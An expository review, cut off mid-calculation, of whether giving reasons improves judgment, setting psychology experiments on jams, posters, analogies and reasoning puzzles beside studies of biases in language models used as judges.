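# Whether giving reasons improves judgment: experiments on people and on language models used as judges

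## Reasons, verdicts and bias: the terms of the question

Giving reasons for a judgment means stating the grounds for a rating, choice or decision. Courts, examiners and hiring committees often have to do this, partly because many people believe that having to give reasons makes people judge better. Psychologists have tested that belief for decades, with mixed results. The question now also applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers and companies use these models to grade text that other models have written, and often instruct the grading model to write out its reasoning before it gives a grade.

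### What a model judge does

A model judge is a language model that scores an answer or chooses the better of two. A verdict is the final score or choice of a judge, human or model. The use of model judges is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), a name that goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). The paper credited model judges with being able to work at a large scale and to explain their verdicts.

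The judge works from a prompt that contains the question, the answer or answers, and some instructions. A sample prompt in the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells the model to rate one response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and leaves a line for step-by-step analysis above the line for the score. In the pairwise format, the prompt holds two answers, A and B, and the model names the better one. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a test of how well models mark students' mathematics, pairwise choice is central to collecting preferences for training, while single scores matter where someone needs an absolute grade, as in marking against a rubric. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a judge giving single scores without a reference answer has little to keep its scores consistent.

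*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists three main jobs for model judges. They measure how good a system's answers are. They supply the reward during training, so the model being trained learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake. And they pick the best of several candidate answers while a system is running. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), letting a judge choose among 4 answers to a medical or scientific question raised the average score by 7.8 points over a single answer, and letting it choose among 40 raised it by 17.2 points. The final grader was itself a language model. Much of the appeal of model judges is their low price. Feng and colleagues estimate that 19,500 verdicts cost less than 7 dollars from a cheap commercial model and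 about 82,000 dollars from human experts, who would need some 100 days.

Some models have a built-in thinking mode, which the user can switch on or off, for writing out their reasoning before they give a verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared the two settings on the same prompts. With other models, the user has to request the reasoning in the prompt, as in the textbook's sample. The order matters because a language model writes one small piece of text at a time and computes each piece from everything before it, so a verdict that follows the reasoning is computed partly from that reasoning.

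### Four situations in which reasons come up

When a judge writes its reasons before its verdict, the reasons can change the verdict, because the judge gives weight to what it wrote and may give less to what it could not put into words. This can make the verdict better or worse. In an experiment with strawberry jams, people who listed their reasons before rating the jams agreed less with expert tasters than people who only rated them.

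Reasons written after a verdict cannot affect it unless the judge may revise it. A person who struggles to justify a grade can go back and change it. A model can also change its verdict within a single reply if it is allowed to continue past the first word. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that model judges sometimes open with the letter for one answer and then reason their way to the other, on 0 to 5.5% of pairs depending on the model. In those cases, software that reads only the opening letter records the opposite of the judge's final verdict.

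A judge may also expect to give reasons before writing any. Psychologists call this expectation accountability. It can affect the verdict by changing how the judge prepares, since a person who expects questions may look harder at the evidence or lean towards what the questioner would like to hear. A similar effect can go unnoticed in experiments on models. Zhang and colleagues had models check answers against a list of criteria in three formats: critique then verdict, verdict then critique, and verdict alone. Verdict then critique had the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. The critique did not exist when the model gave its verdict, so any real advantage over the verdict alone must come from the instructions, which announced that an explanation would follow. The difference may be chance. Caution is also needed because the correct labels came from a majority vote of three stronger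 models, with no human check.

Finally, a judge may look for arguments against its own view, which is called considering the opposite. In ordinary reason-giving, someone who asks "why do I think so?" mostly collects support. Searching for counterarguments, either before giving a verdict or when reviewing it, could change the verdict by bringing in evidence the judge had overlooked.

Evidence about one of these situations is weak evidence about another. Even if people judge better when they expect to face questions, a model may not judge better when it writes a paragraph first.

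### Accuracy and consistency

A cue is a feature that should not affect the verdict but may, such as an answer's position, its length or a claim that most people prefer it. A judge is biased by a cue when the cue systematically shifts the judge's verdicts. Two easily confused measures help detect this bias.

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that agree with the correct or expert answer. Consistency is the share of verdicts that stay the same when someone adds a cue or swaps the order of the answers, whether or not those verdicts are correct.

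A hypothetical judge that always picks the longer of two answers shows why a consistency figure means little unless the reader knows which cue the researchers tested. If the longer answer is the better one in 60 of 100 pairs, the judge's accuracy is 60%. Swapping the order of the answers in every pair changes none of its verdicts, so its consistency is 100%, and a test of order alone would find nothing wrong. If researchers then pad the worse answer in every pair with empty phrases until it is the longer one, the judge picks the worse answer every time and its accuracy drops to 0%. Its verdict changes in the 60 pairs it used to judge correctly and stays the same in the other 40, so its consistency under padding is 40%.

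A judge's inconsistency sets a minimum on its number of errors. If a judge changes its choice on 20 of 100 pairs when the order is reversed, one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs must be wrong, so at least 20 of its 200 verdicts are errors. Feng and colleagues apply the same logic to whole rankings. They count the fewest verdicts that would have to change to remove all contradictions from a judge's preferences, and the judge must have made at least that many mistakes.

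A model judge can also give different verdicts when sent the same prompt twice. Ye and colleagues therefore measure both a "robustness rate", which is consistency in the sense above, and a "consistency rate", which is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the prompt is repeated. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract the share of verdicts that change on repetition from the share that change with a cue. If a cue changes 12 verdicts in 100 and repetition changes 5, the cue accounts for 7.

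Lukassen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, still rewards padding, while five 2026 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, penalize it. Penalizing padding is also a bias, and it does harm when the padded answer is the better one. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for the 2026 models, against 37 and 21 for the two older ones. Small models do worse. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the tiny Qwen3-1.7B changed 32% of its verdicts after a swap and the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7%, though these figures include chance changes.

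A judge can be very steady and still strongly biased. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On one of the two sets of questions, six of the eight repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts. But all eight were biased in at least three of twelve tests, and rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

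Accuracy scores can also miss inconsistent verdicts. Some of the judges that Villuri and colleagues tested do not always begin their reply with a verdict, and when software forces them to choose at the start, they mostly pick whichever answer came first. On 924 such pairs, 89.7% of the forced choices changed when the answers were swapped, against 47.5% when the judge could finish writing. Yet accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of ten conditions.

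A last difficulty is that an open question, unlike a sum, has no single correct answer. Accuracy then usually means agreement with human preferences, and people disagree. Feng and colleagues cite agreement rates of 66% and 63% between annotators on two widely used collections. In their own test, 20 graduate-level judges compared pairs of answers, with different people seeing the two orders of each pair. The verdicts on the two orders conflicted in 14.5% of easy cases and 33.2% of hard ones, but these figures combine the effect of order with disagreement between judges.

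### What one might expect from writing reasons

The hope is that writing out reasons slows the judge down and exposes weak grounds. A judge comparing two answers point by point may notice an error it would have skimmed over, and "it is longer" looks like a poor reason once it is written down. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) holds that explanations make a model's verdicts more accurate and closer to human ones. Jayarao and colleagues report results in the same direction for small models, whose consistency under various cues averaged about 91% with thinking switched on and about 85% without it.

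The opposite expectation has two versions. In one, a judge that relies on its own written notes gives too much weight to qualities that are easy to describe, such as an answer's structure or tone, when the quality that matters may be hard to put into words. Zhang and colleagues suggest something close to this for weaker model judges, whose verdicts may follow an inaccurate critique they have just written.

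In the other version, rationalisation, something else has already settled the verdict and the reasons only defend it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, test for it by changing only the labels that say what kind of system produced each of two summaries of a document. If the ranking or the explanation changes with the labels, the explanation cannot rest on the texts alone. They found substantial changes of this kind. As a remedy, they have the judge write notes with quoted passages before it states any preference, forbid changes to the notes, and derive the scores from them. Ye and colleagues describe a related case in which a judge kept giving higher scores to answers that had been revised, but its explanations never mentioned the revision.

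These expectations lead to different predictions. If writing out reasons exposes weak grounds, accuracy should rise and cues should have less influence. If it brings in whatever is easy to say, accuracy should fall below that of verdicts given without reasons. If it only produces rationalisations, the verdicts should stay about the same, still influenced by the cue but accompanied by a convincing explanation. Telling these apart requires comparing verdicts given with and without reasons, because the reasons alone don't show which has happened. The answer quite possibly differs from task to task.

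### From people to models

Experiments on people can suggest what to look for in models, but only tests on models can show whether it is there. A mechanism carries over only if whatever produces it in people is also present in the model. For example, if accountability works because people worry about their reputation, a model that will never meet its questioner lacks the cause. But models learn from text that people wrote for an audience, so an instruction to prepare for questions might bring out the same careful manner without the worry.

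Similar behaviour in people and models does not establish a shared cause. Because emotional wording changes model judges' verdicts, Ye and colleagues suggest that the models may have inherited the human affect heuristic, the habit of letting feelings stand in for an evaluation. But the models in their tests mostly marked emotional answers down, which a judge trained to favour a neutral style would also do. Judges' treatment of padding has also changed, with older models rewarding it and those of 2026 penalising it. Lukassen and colleagues cannot say what caused this change because the training data are not public, but a tendency that reverses between generations of models is unlikely to be a fixed inheritance from human psychology.

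Models have one advantage over people as experimental subjects. A person remembers a pair they have judged, which is why Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different people. A model that starts afresh each time has no memory of the pair, so the same model can judge it both with and without reasons. However, a thousand verdicts from one model are more like a thousand answers from one person than a survey of a thousand people, and the next version of that model may judge differently.

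## Rating jams and choosing courses: Wilson and Schooler's experiments

The best-known evidence that giving reasons can make a judgment worse comes from two experiments on college students, one about strawberry jams and one about choosing courses. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared the students' preferences with expert opinion. Before rating or choosing, some of the students analyzed why they felt as they did about the options. Their preferences were further from the experts' than those of students who had not done this.

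### Five jams

In the first experiment, 49 students tasted five strawberry jams and then rated how much they liked each one. The researchers had picked jams that covered a range of quality, based on trained tasters' ratings. Between tasting and rating, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. The other half, the control group, wrote down why they had chosen their university major. Because both groups had to list reasons, the act of writing alone cannot explain a difference between them.

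The students' ranking of the jams had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking in the control group and 0.11 in the group that gave reasons. Ben Newell and David Shanks, psychologists who criticize how others have used the experiment, report these figures in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*.

A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. For one taster and five jams it is 1 − S/20, where S is the sum of the squared differences between the taster's rank and the experts' rank for each jam. A taster who only swaps the experts' top two jams has S = 2 and a correlation of 0.9. If the taster puts the experts' favourite fourth and keeps the other jams in order, S is 12 and the correlation is 0.4. If the favourite comes last, S is 20 and the correlation is 0. The control group's 0.55 therefore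 indicates fairly rough agreement with the experts, and 0.11 indicates almost none.

### Choosing courses

The second experiment was larger, with 243 students, and concerned a decision that mattered more to them, which courses to take the following semester. One group analysed their reasons for liking or disliking the courses, another evaluated every attribute of every course, and a control group did neither. The first two groups both made choices that matched expert opinion less closely than the control group's did.

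Expert opinion on the courses meant evaluations by other students, as Wilson, Lisle and colleagues explain in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, their 1993 follow-up to the two experiments.

Evaluating every attribute is close to what many people would recommend for a hard decision. Newell and Shanks quote a 1772 letter in which Benjamin Franklin advised the scientist Joseph Priestley to list the arguments for and against in two columns, add to them for several days and then weigh them against each other. A student who evaluates every attribute doesn't have to explain a feeling and can't leave out a point because it didn't come to mind. This is also the human procedure most like a scoring rubric, with which a model judge marks each criterion in turn. If it also moved people's judgments away from the experts', searching for reasons cannot be the only cause of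 the shift.

### Two mechanisms

Wilson and Schooler proposed a separate explanation for each kind of thinking. They suggested that analyzing reasons draws people's attention to criteria that are not the best ones, and people then base their choice on those criteria. According to Wilson and colleagues' more detailed account, people form an overall feeling about a thing by weighting its attributes, and they often cannot say what the weights are. When someone asks them why they feel as they do, they come up with reasons that are easy to call to mind and sound plausible, but that may have played little part in the original feeling. If the reasons conflict with that feeling, people adopt the attitude the reasons imply, at least for a time.

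An invented example shows how this can reverse a preference. Suppose that jam A scores 8 for taste and 4 for texture, and that jam B scores 5 for taste and 8 for texture. A student who eats without thinking about it gives taste a weight of 0.8 and texture a weight of 0.2:

- Jam A: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2
- Jam B: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.6

Now the student has to write down reasons. Taste is hard to describe beyond "nice" or "fruity", but "lumpy" and "smooth" come easily, and texture takes over the page. The weights move to 0.3 for taste and 0.7 for texture:

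- Jam A: 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.2
- Jam B: 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.1

The student now prefers jam B, although neither the jams nor the student's opinions of their taste and texture have changed. With these scores, the order flips when the weight on taste falls below 4/7, or about 0.57. A smaller shift would not change the ranking, so the mechanism does not predict that giving reasons always changes a choice. The student is also no less decided than before, since the gap between the jams was 1.6 points in favour of A and is now 1.9 points in favour of B.

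The explanation for the effect of rating every attribute is that it makes judgments more moderate, so people tell the options apart less well. Suppose one course has excellent teaching (9 out of 10), another has poor teaching (3 out of 10), and teaching is what will matter to the student. Both courses score 6 on five minor attributes, such as the time of day. A student who goes by the teaching sees a gap of 6 points. A student who rates all six attributes and averages them gets 6.5 for the good course and 5.5 for the poor one. The order is still right, but the gap is now only 1 point, and ordinary changes in mood or attention can reverse the order. If each overall rating varies at random with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the student would put the poor course first about once in 400 times with the gap of 6 and about once in 3 times with the gap of 1.

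Averaging six attributes also changes the weights, since teaching goes from counting for everything to counting for a sixth. The two explanations still predict different ratings. If people shift weight to a few easily stated criteria, their highest and lowest ratings should stay as far apart as before, with different options at the top and bottom. If their judgments become more moderate, these ratings should move closer together. Wilson and colleagues report that in the 1991 experiments, students who analysed reasons had no narrower a range of ratings than control students. That fits a shift of weights and counts against the idea that listing reasons only leaves people undecided.

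Both explanations assume that the first, unexamined reaction was a fairly good one. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that changing the weights leads to a worse preference if the original weights were close to the best ones. If texture really were what the student in the example would care about after a month of breakfasts, writing down reasons would have corrected a mistake. In *Reflections on Conscious Reflection*, a later chapter on how reason analysis impairs judgment, Halberstadt and Wilson (2008) hold that people are right to trust their intuitions in some circumstances, but that unwanted or invalid information can contaminate an intuition without the person noticing. They discuss both preferences, such as liking a sports team, and predictions, such as whether that team will win its next game. A prediction turns out right or wrong whatever the experts think, so it allows a cleaner test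 of whether reasons do harm than a preference for jam does.

### Whether experts are the right standard

In accounts of the jam experiment, "worse" judgments are those that agree less with the experts'. This is an odd measure for a matter of taste, as Wilson and colleagues conceded two years after the original paper. They wrote that if a student prefers a different brand from the experts and is happy with the choice, it is hard to see what harm this does.

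The experts' ratings still have some merit as a standard. They existed independently of the experiment, so neither group had a built-in advantage. The control students' correlation of 0.55 also suggests that untrained and trained tasters respond to some of the same qualities. If writing reasons had only made the students more aware of what they liked, one might have expected that agreement to survive, but it almost disappeared. The correlation of 0.11 for the students who gave reasons does not show whether their ratings scattered more or less at random or whether each student settled on a personal criterion that suited them perfectly well.

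The standard for the courses is better in one way, because student evaluations record what people thought of a course after taking it, which is roughly what someone choosing a course would like to know. But the evaluations are still averages. A student who needs a dull statistics course for a degree makes no mistake by choosing it, and a group of students who thought hard about their own needs might well have good reasons to choose less popular courses.

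### The poster experiment

In 1993 Wilson and colleagues judged choices by the participants' own later opinion instead of by expert opinion. They asked whether people who analysed their reasons would regret what they chose. Janis and Mann's influential 1977 book on decision-making had argued that people who fail to decide carefully and analytically are most likely to feel regret afterwards, but Wilson and colleagues expected the opposite.

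They showed five posters to each of 43 undergraduate women at the University of Virginia. Two were reproductions of paintings, one by Monet and one by Van Gogh, which people had liked in a pretest. The other three were humorous and had done much worse in the pretest: a cartoon of animals in a hot air balloon and two photographs of cats with captions. Some of the women, chosen at random, received a questionnaire asking why they liked or disliked each poster. The others answered questions about their major, their reasons for attending the university and their career plans.

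The researchers tried to keep the participants from feeling watched. They told the women who wrote reasons that they would not have to hand in their answers, and the experimenter threw the sheets into a waste bin in front of them. All the women then rated the posters from 1 to 9 in private and put the ratings through a slot in a covered box. Afterwards, the experimenter unexpectedly told each woman that she could take one poster home, and left the room while she chose. The posters were rolled up in bins with only the blank side showing. The researchers learned which one she had taken by counting those that remained.

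| Poster | Liking, control | Liking, reasons | Chosen by, control | Chosen by, reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 6.62 | 5.50 | 33% | 23% |
| Monet | 7.48 | 6.59 | 62% | 41% |
| Balloon cartoon | 3.88 | 6.17 | 0% | 9% |
| Cat on a rope | 4.00 | 5.39 | 0% | 18% |
| Cat at a fence | 3.76 | 4.83 | 5% | 9% |

In the control group, 20 of 21 women took one of the paintings, compared with 14 of 22 in the group that gave reasons. Giving reasons lowered the women's ratings of the paintings and raised their ratings of the humorous posters.

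The control group rated the paintings about 3.2 points higher than the humorous posters, while the women who gave reasons rated them only about 0.6 points higher. Each woman's own range, her highest rating minus her lowest, did not differ significantly between the groups. The women who gave reasons still had clear individual favourites, but they disagreed more with one another about which posters those were. This is the pattern expected from a shift of weights, although the group averages alone would suggest that giving reasons had moderated the women's judgments.

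The written reasons are consistent with this. On average the women gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it. For the paintings the numbers were 1.59 and 1.20, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Yet the control group overwhelmingly preferred the paintings. The appeal of the paintings was apparently harder to put into words than the appeal of the humorous posters. An assistant scored how much liking each woman's reasons expressed, and these scores correlated at 0.93 with the ratings the women gave after writing their reasons.

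About three and a half weeks later, on average, a second experimenter, who did not know which group each woman had been in, phoned them and reached 40 of the 43. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it over the summer, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. On a common scale where the average of all participants is zero, satisfaction was 0.26 in the control group and −0.26 in the group that had given reasons. A difference that large would come up by chance about 2 times in 100. On the day they chose, the women who gave reasons had rated their posters as highly as the control group had.

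Wilson and colleagues explain the drop as a return to the women's usual way of seeing pictures. People don't analyse a poster every time they walk past it, so the reasons faded. If this explanation is right, the women whose reasons led them to choose a humorous poster should be disappointed, and those who chose a painting despite giving reasons should be content.

The data support this only in part. The six women who gave reasons, took a humorous poster and answered the telephone were the least satisfied, at −0.45. But the 14 who gave reasons and took a painting were also less satisfied than the control women who took one, at −0.10 against 0.23. Since most women in both groups took paintings, most of the difference between the groups appears among women who chose the same kind of poster. Some of them may have switched between the Monet and the Van Gogh, and the women who took paintings in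 the two groups are not strictly comparable, because they were not randomly assigned to take one. Writing down what was wrong with a picture may also make a person like it less later on, which would be a lasting effect of giving reasons and not a return to normal. The researchers warn that numbers this small cannot settle the matter. The experiment does establish the overall difference in satisfaction fairly well, because the women were randomly assigned to give reasons or not.

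The poster study addresses the complaint about experts, but it has few participants, all of them women at one university, and only five posters. People may also tire of a humorous poster faster than of a painting, in which case analysing reasons would have led them towards posters that were pleasant on the day but tiresome by the end of term.

### Newell and Shanks's objections

Newell and Shanks do not dispute that the jam ratings changed. They question why they changed, and whether the change was for the worse.

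One possible explanation is that the students wanted to appear consistent. In the jam experiment too, the liking they expressed in their reasons agreed very closely with the ratings they then gave. A student who has just written that a jam is pleasantly fruity, and who suspects that somebody will compare the reasons with the ratings, has a motive to rate it highly. If this explains the results, giving reasons changed only what the students were prepared to report, not what they liked. The precautions in the poster experiment make this less likely, at least for posters. The women saw their reasons go into the bin, rated the posters in private and chose one unobserved, yet their choices still differed from those of women who gave no reasons. If they had only wanted to look consistent to others, they could have taken the Monet. But they may also have wanted to be consistent in their own eyes,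 and the precautions could not rule that out.

The objection about timing is that most of the students tasted all five jams before they wrote about any of them. By the time they reached the last jam on the list, they were working from memory, having tasted the others in between, and may have relied on whatever features they could still recall. Newell and Shanks point to a footnote in the original paper about an early version of the experiment, in which participants wrote their reasons immediately after tasting each jam. Their ratings agreed more closely with the experts'. This is weak evidence because there were only five participants, but it suggests an experiment that would be easy to run.

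A study by the psychologist Nalini Ambady, which Newell and Shanks also describe, suggests that timing alone does not explain the effect. People watched short clips of teachers and rated how effective the teachers were. One group only gave ratings, another counted backwards from 1,000 in nines while watching, a third spent a minute after each clip listing reasons, and a fourth sat idle for a minute before rating. The group that listed reasons was much less accurate than the other three, which did about equally well. This group wrote about each clip as soon as it ended, and the idle group's results show that a minute's wait did no harm by itself. Timing may still matter for jam, though, because flavours may fade from memory in a way that a teacher's manner does not.

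Newell and Shanks also suggest that giving reasons may do harm only when a thing is hard to put into words, as jam is for students, who lack the vocabulary of professional tasters. Wilson and colleagues agree that the effect has limits of this kind. They remark that there are only a few plausible reasons for liking a can opener, and that these are probably the true ones. The poster experiment provides a rough test of whether knowing a subject matters. Among women who had taken few art courses, giving reasons cut the average rating of the paintings from 7.39 to 5.56 and raised that of the humorous posters from 3.63 to 6.08. Among women who had taken more, the paintings went from 6.25 to 6.50 and the humorous posters from 4.17 to 4.97. The researchers' explanation is that a person who knows a subject holds opinions about it that mostly agree with one another, so whichever ones come to mind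 will imply the same verdict. But they knew the art background of only 35 women, and a difference this large between the two groups would arise by chance about one time in ten.

Some kinds of reflection seem to be harmless. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier work in which people focused on their feelings without trying to explain them, and their attitudes did not shift as they do when people analyse their reasons. Thinking for longer may not prevent this shift, since people who analysed their reasons on four separate occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did it once.

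The most general objection, from Newell and Shanks, is that very few studies show that giving reasons makes choices objectively worse, rather than less like those of people who answered on impression. This is plainly right for the jams. The poster experiment weakens the objection, because people who gave reasons were later less satisfied with their own choices, which almost anyone would count as a worse outcome. Settling the question requires tasks with a checkable answer, and researchers have since run reason-analysis experiments on such tasks.

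They also object that others have made the experiment a stock argument for trusting the unconscious mind. A teaching video based on it, by Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel of New York University, claims that in most cases people have no idea why they feel the way they do. Wilson and Schooler drew a milder conclusion, that the unexamined choice is worth making "at least at times", and they did not test unconscious thinking. Separate studies did, by having people choose among fictional cars after either deliberating or solving anagrams. In one early study, 60% of the distracted people picked the best car, against 25% of those who deliberated. Many later researchers could not reproduce this, and an experiment with almost 400 participants found no advantage for distraction. These failures do not count against the jam experiment, because both of the groups it compared spent the interval writing.

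### Replications

A limited search found no study that repeated either 1991 experiment with the same procedure and new participants. The closest was Tordesillas and Chaiken's *Thinking too much or too little* (1999), in which students reported which college courses they intended to take. They changed parts of the procedure to re-examine the mechanisms behind the effect.

The support is indirect. The poster experiment found a similar shift with different objects and a better standard, but it came from the same research group. Ambady's study came from outside that group and found that reason analysis harmed a quite different sort of judgment. Together these studies make it fairly believable that reason analysis can shift an evaluation, but they are much weaker evidence of how far. The drop from 0.55 to 0.11 comes from 49 students, about 25 in each group, and five jams. Small experiments tend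 to exaggerate the effects they detect, since only a large difference will stand out from the noise. The choice of jams matters as much as the number of students. If the best of the five had also been the easiest to praise in words, the same instructions might have brought the students closer to the experts.

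## Tasks on which writing a justification helps, and tasks on which it hurts

In the jam and poster experiments, giving reasons changed what people liked, but critics could answer that a changed liking is not a mistake. McMackin and Slovic (2000) avoided this problem in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?* by measuring the quality of judgments objectively. In their laboratory study, explicit reasoning made people's judgments worse on a task they called intuitive and better on a task they called analytic.

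If that is right, the effect of giving reasons on judgment depends on the kind of task. Comparing one task of each kind cannot show which difference between the kinds matters, because any two tasks differ in several ways at once, such as subject matter and difficulty. The argument also becomes circular if a task is called intuitive because giving reasons hurt judgment on it. To avoid this, someone has to describe the tasks without looking at the results.

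The psychologist Kenneth Hammond ordered tasks by how strongly they induce people to think intuitively or analytically, as Hogarth (2002) explains in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*. Analysis proceeds in steps that a person can make explicit, while intuition combines many pieces of information without such steps. Hammond and his colleagues studied experienced highway engineers who judged the safety of roads, and the results supported the idea that judgments are more accurate when the way of thinking suits the task.

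Intuition and explicit reasoning also produce different kinds of error. Hogarth imagines a shopper who glances at the trolley and expects a bill of about $100, and a clerk whose adding machine gives $2,376.53 because of a misplaced decimal point. The glance is usually close but rarely exact, while the calculation is usually exact but occasionally far off. If the clerk makes an error of about $2,300 on one bill in ten, the average error is $230 a bill, much larger than that of a shopper who is always $10 out. But the clerk gets the other nine bills exactly right, and the shopper gets none exactly right. Whether explicit reasoning helps can therefore depend on whether the researcher counts correct answers or averages the errors.

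### Faces and stories

Memory for faces is the best-known case in which putting something into words does harm. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler, the co-author of the jam experiment, and Engstler-Schooler showed people a picture of a face and had some of them describe it. Those who described the face did worse on a later recognition test than those who had not. The researchers called this verbal overshadowing. They reasoned that faces are very hard to describe, and that the new memory of the description interfered with the memory of the face. Later experiments found similar effects for colours, maps, tastes and music.

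A face recognition test has right answers, but it tests memory, and describing a face is not giving a reason. Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999), in *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy*, used a task closer to ordinary judgment. Students read pairs of short stories and rated how well the two stories in each pair matched, from 1 (extremely spurious) to 5 (extremely sound).

In one of the stories, a hunter shoots featherless arrows at a hawk and misses. The hawk gives him some of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. Some students read this alongside a story with the same plot but entirely different characters. In it, a country that makes clever computers is attacked by a neighbour with badly aimed missiles. The country offers to sell the neighbour some computers, and the neighbour promises never to attack again. Other students read a story with similar characters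 but a different plot, in which an eagle gives a sportsman her feathers in return for the same promise, and he later shoots her with a bolt that carries them. The remaining versions shared both plot and characters with the original, or neither. All the versions shared some individual events with the original, such as an attack.

People who make no special effort are fairly good at this task and give more weight to a shared plot than to shared characters. Sieck and colleagues predicted that writing reasons would weaken this preference, because a plot is a chain of causes and is much harder to put into words than the fact that both stories are about birds. They cite an earlier experiment in which 60% of people who had to write down how two stories were alike left out the shared chain of events completely.

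In the first experiment, 72 students read each pair for two minutes and then spent three minutes writing their reasons for the rating they were about to give, writing down what they remembered of the first story, or doing a crossword. The second experiment had 128 participants and an extra group who gave their ratings straight after reading. These are its average ratings:

| Second story compared with the first | Rated at once | Crossword | Recalled story | Gave reasons |
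|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same plot, similar characters | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Same plot, different characters | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Different plot, similar characters | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Different plot, different characters | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

Students who gave reasons rated the true analogies, which had the same plot but different characters, about as highly as the other students did, but they gave much higher ratings to stories that were only superficially alike. The gap between these two kinds of pair was 0.8 points for students who rated at once, 1.1 for those who did a crossword and 0.4 for those who gave reasons.

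Of the two effects, the one on overall generosity is better supported. Writing reasons raised the average rating by 0.85 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.60 in the second. One cause is that students wrote mostly about similarities. In the second experiment, each student listed an average of 27 similarities and 3.5 differences over eight pairs. Recalling the first story also raised ratings, though by less, which suggests that going over the material makes the stories' shared points more prominent even without written reasons.

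The loss of discrimination is smaller and less certain. It was not statistically significant in the first experiment. In the second, it was 0.37 standard deviations compared with the groups that wrote nothing and 0.11 compared with the group that recalled a story. Pooling both experiments gave a probability of about 97% that giving reasons reduces discrimination. Among students who gave reasons, the correlations between writing more about plots and being better at telling true analogies from false ones were 0.09 and 0.21, too weak to rule out chance.

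The written reasons were also often vague or wrong. In the second experiment, students spelled out only about a fifth of their plot comparisons. The rest were vague remarks like "the themes are the same". A third of all claims that two plots matched were wrong. Students could have quickly caught such mistakes by rereading the stories, but the instructions forbade looking back, so they wrote their reasons from memory. The experiment is therefore a fair test of reasons that nobody checks, but a poor guide to judges who can reread the material while writing.

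### Puzzles and expert advice

Older research on problem solving is more favourable to giving reasons. Sieck and colleagues cite a 1962 study in which people did better at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving discs between pegs one at a time, when they had to give a reason for each move. Students also learn more from worked examples when they explain the steps to themselves.

*Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training* (Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol, 2020) reports the largest experiment on plain requests for a justification. The researchers recruited 1,748 people online in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to seven groups of roughly 250. Everyone answered four short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, you overtake the runner in second place and have to say what place you are now in. Many people say first, but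 the answer is second, since the leader is still ahead.

One group had to explain each answer in at least one sentence, on the same screen as the answer, so they could still change the answer after writing the reason. They scored 0.47 standard deviations higher than people who just answered the puzzles, and 0.40 higher than people who had done the same unrelated writing exercise beforehand. If scores are normally distributed, an advantage of 0.40 puts the average person in the explaining group ahead of about 66% of that second comparison group.

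Extra time may explain some of this gain, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it. The people who gave reasons spent 250 seconds on the puzzles, and the comparison group spent 77. Another group was told to think for at least 20 seconds about each puzzle, and its scores hardly differed from those of the groups with no such instructions. This evidence is weakened by the fact that 45% of the group answered at least one puzzle too early, and the group as a whole spent only 91 seconds on the puzzles. *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2020) tested instructions about speed on 1,706 people, using classic problems in statistical reasoning. Instructions to think slowly gave at most a small benefit over no instructions, while instructions to think fast clearly hurt performance. However, the two experiments used different problems.

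A request for reasons may also work as a warning. Someone who has to explain why overtaking the runner in second place puts them in first may suspect a trick and reread the question. Isler and colleagues trained another group to notice three common errors of thinking, and this group improved about as much as the people who gave reasons. Combining the training with the request for reasons worked no better than either alone, as one would expect if both mainly made people more alert to mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that the puzzles reward careful reading, and it is unclear how much people would gain on longer or less artificial problems.

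Giving reasons is also more likely to help on the puzzles because their designers chose questions on which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, so people lose little by abandoning it.

In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) had 128 people choose the better of two shares, 60 times each. For each choice, participants saw the predictions of four experts and how often each expert had been right in the past. Some participants were told to decide spontaneously and quickly, and others to decide consciously and take their time. Those told to take their time made choices closer to the statistically correct ones.

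One of the tasks shows what "correct" means here. Four experts have been right 87%, 87%, 76% and 60% of the time. The first recommends both shares, so that advice does not help to choose between them. The second recommends only share A, and the third and fourth recommend only share B. Counting recommendations gives B three and A two. The correct method treats the experts as independent and multiplies their odds of being right:

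- For A: 0.87 / 0.13 = 6.7
- For B: (0.76 / 0.24) × (0.60 / 0.40) = 3.17 × 1.5 = 4.75

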